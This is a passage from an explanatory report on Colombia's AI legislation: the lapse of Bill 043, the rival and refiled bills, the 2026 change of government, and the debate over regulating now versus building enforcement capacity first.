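Amazon's tool would have fallen under the yellow level. On paper, the green level was stricter than the EU Act, which does not require a streaming service to disclose that AI recommends its films.

The bill would also have created test zones for new systems, rules on civil and criminal liability, and a supervisory authority led by MinCiencias. Choosing MinCiencias was questionable because it promotes AI research and development, so it would have been supervising a technology it was also trying to spread. CONPES 4144 had assigned Dapre to design the governance model, which suggests that the government had not settled who should be in charge.

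President Gustavo Petro asked Congress on 8 September to treat Bill 043 as urgent, according to the official record (Gaceta del Congreso, 2025). A favourable report for the first committee debate followed on 4 December (Gaceta del Congreso, *Informe de Ponencia Positiva para primer debate*, 2025). A rival, Bill 042, proposed a framework for AI's "promotion, development and responsible use" (Gaceta del Congreso, *Informe de ponencia para primer debate del Proyecto de Ley número 42*, 2025). In March 2026, a multisector group sent Congress comments on Bill 043 (Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor, *Intervención ciudadana colectiva*, 2026).

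Bill 043 lapsed without a vote on 19 June 2026, a day before the end of the legislative year, despite the president's request for urgency. It was the second general AI bill to lapse in about a year, after Bill 442 of 2025, which also drew on the EU Act. Congress ran out of time and never rejected the idea of risk levels.

At least three new general bills appeared within a month, by Revista Raya's count. One of them, Bill 025 of 2026, largely repeats Bill 043 but adds principles on local knowledge and free competition, as Adolfo Gómez of the law firm Garrigues explains in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026). Because the old bill lapsed, a new one must go through every debate from the beginning.

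In *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley* (2026), Lozano criticises two of the new bills, including one by Senator John Amaya Rodríguez, for covering risk and discrimination but not job losses. In July 2026, the right-wing party Centro Democrático drafted a bill on AI at work, *Armonización de la Inteligencia Artificial para el Trabajo*.

### The new government and the policy's promises

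President Abelardo de la Espriella took office in August 2026, so a new government must carry out most of CONPES 4144. Semana reported that month that AI regulation was on the government's agenda. However, Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla of the law firm Serrano Martínez told the magazine that he did not expect the government to back the refiled bill as it stood, because such rules could hurt the industry. This was his forecast, not an official position. The government's priorities for the end of the year's session included a fiscal adjustment law and an anti-terrorism statute, according to El Espectador's *El Congreso entra en su recta final* (2026).

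The new government is also addressing AI in public procurement. On 27 November 2026, El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026) reported on a draft guide by Colombia Compra Eficiente for using AI in state contracting. The guide is separate from the mechanism for buying security products that the policy asked the agency to set up.

National public bodies also have MinTIC's guide to responsible use. MinCiencias was to create an expert council in 2025. Bill 043 would have given a council of the same name a basis in law, with unpaid members from several sectors. The bill failed, but CONPES 4144 does not make the council depend on a law. Neither the guide nor the council would directly help the rejected job applicant, because the guide does not bind private employers and the council is advisory and does not hear complaints.

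### Rules now or capacity first

Those who would wait have a good argument about enforcement. Regulators have to read vendors' documents, question their tests and defend fines in court. The World Bank's finding on weak data protection supervision and the SIC's monthly load of complaints suggest that Colombia would struggle with this. A demanding law that the state cannot enforce adds costs for careful companies without changing how careless ones behave. In El Cronista's *Cambian las escuelas*, experts who welcomed the government's bill warned that its effect would depend on the state's capacity. Even the EU, with far more money and staff, postponed its high-risk rules because the standards were not ready.

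The technology industry's trade body made a weaker argument when it asked Congress to shelve Bill 043. Lozano reports that it said 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and only 2.4% of these use AI today. The DNP gives the same 2.4%, from a source published in 2020, so the figure predates ChatGPT and is a poor guide to AI use in 2026. Even if it were still right, very few small or medium-sized companies would have anything to comply with.

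On the other side, Lozano argues that AI is already affecting people while Congress delays. One of his examples is journalist Camilo Andrés García's investigation of a Facebook page with 1,146 AI-generated videos and 384.5 million views. Fifty of the videos mentioned De la Espriella, and all of those favoured his government, using fictional reporters and witnesses. García did not identify who runs the page or link it to the campaign or the government.

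The case shows that voluntary measures leave a gap, but also that a disclosure rule would have limits. Facebook had labelled the videos as AI content, roughly as such a rule would require, and García still found users who believed them. He told Revista Raya that much of the Colombian debate ignores how people already use AI, and that lawmakers should start there.

*Regulación inteligente* (Viloria Núñez, 2026) takes a position between the two camps. It calls for institutions that can carry out the rules, with coordination and technical leadership, while authorities in each sector keep their existing powers. For hiring, this could mean starting with a few duties that cost the state little: employers would tell applicants about the software, keep its logs and explain rejections on request. Applicants, judges and the SIC could use that information under existing Colombian laws. Judging the quality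 of a vendor's bias tests requires specialists, so that duty could reasonably come later. The argument about capacity therefore supports passing a smaller law than Bill 043 rather than having no binding rules.
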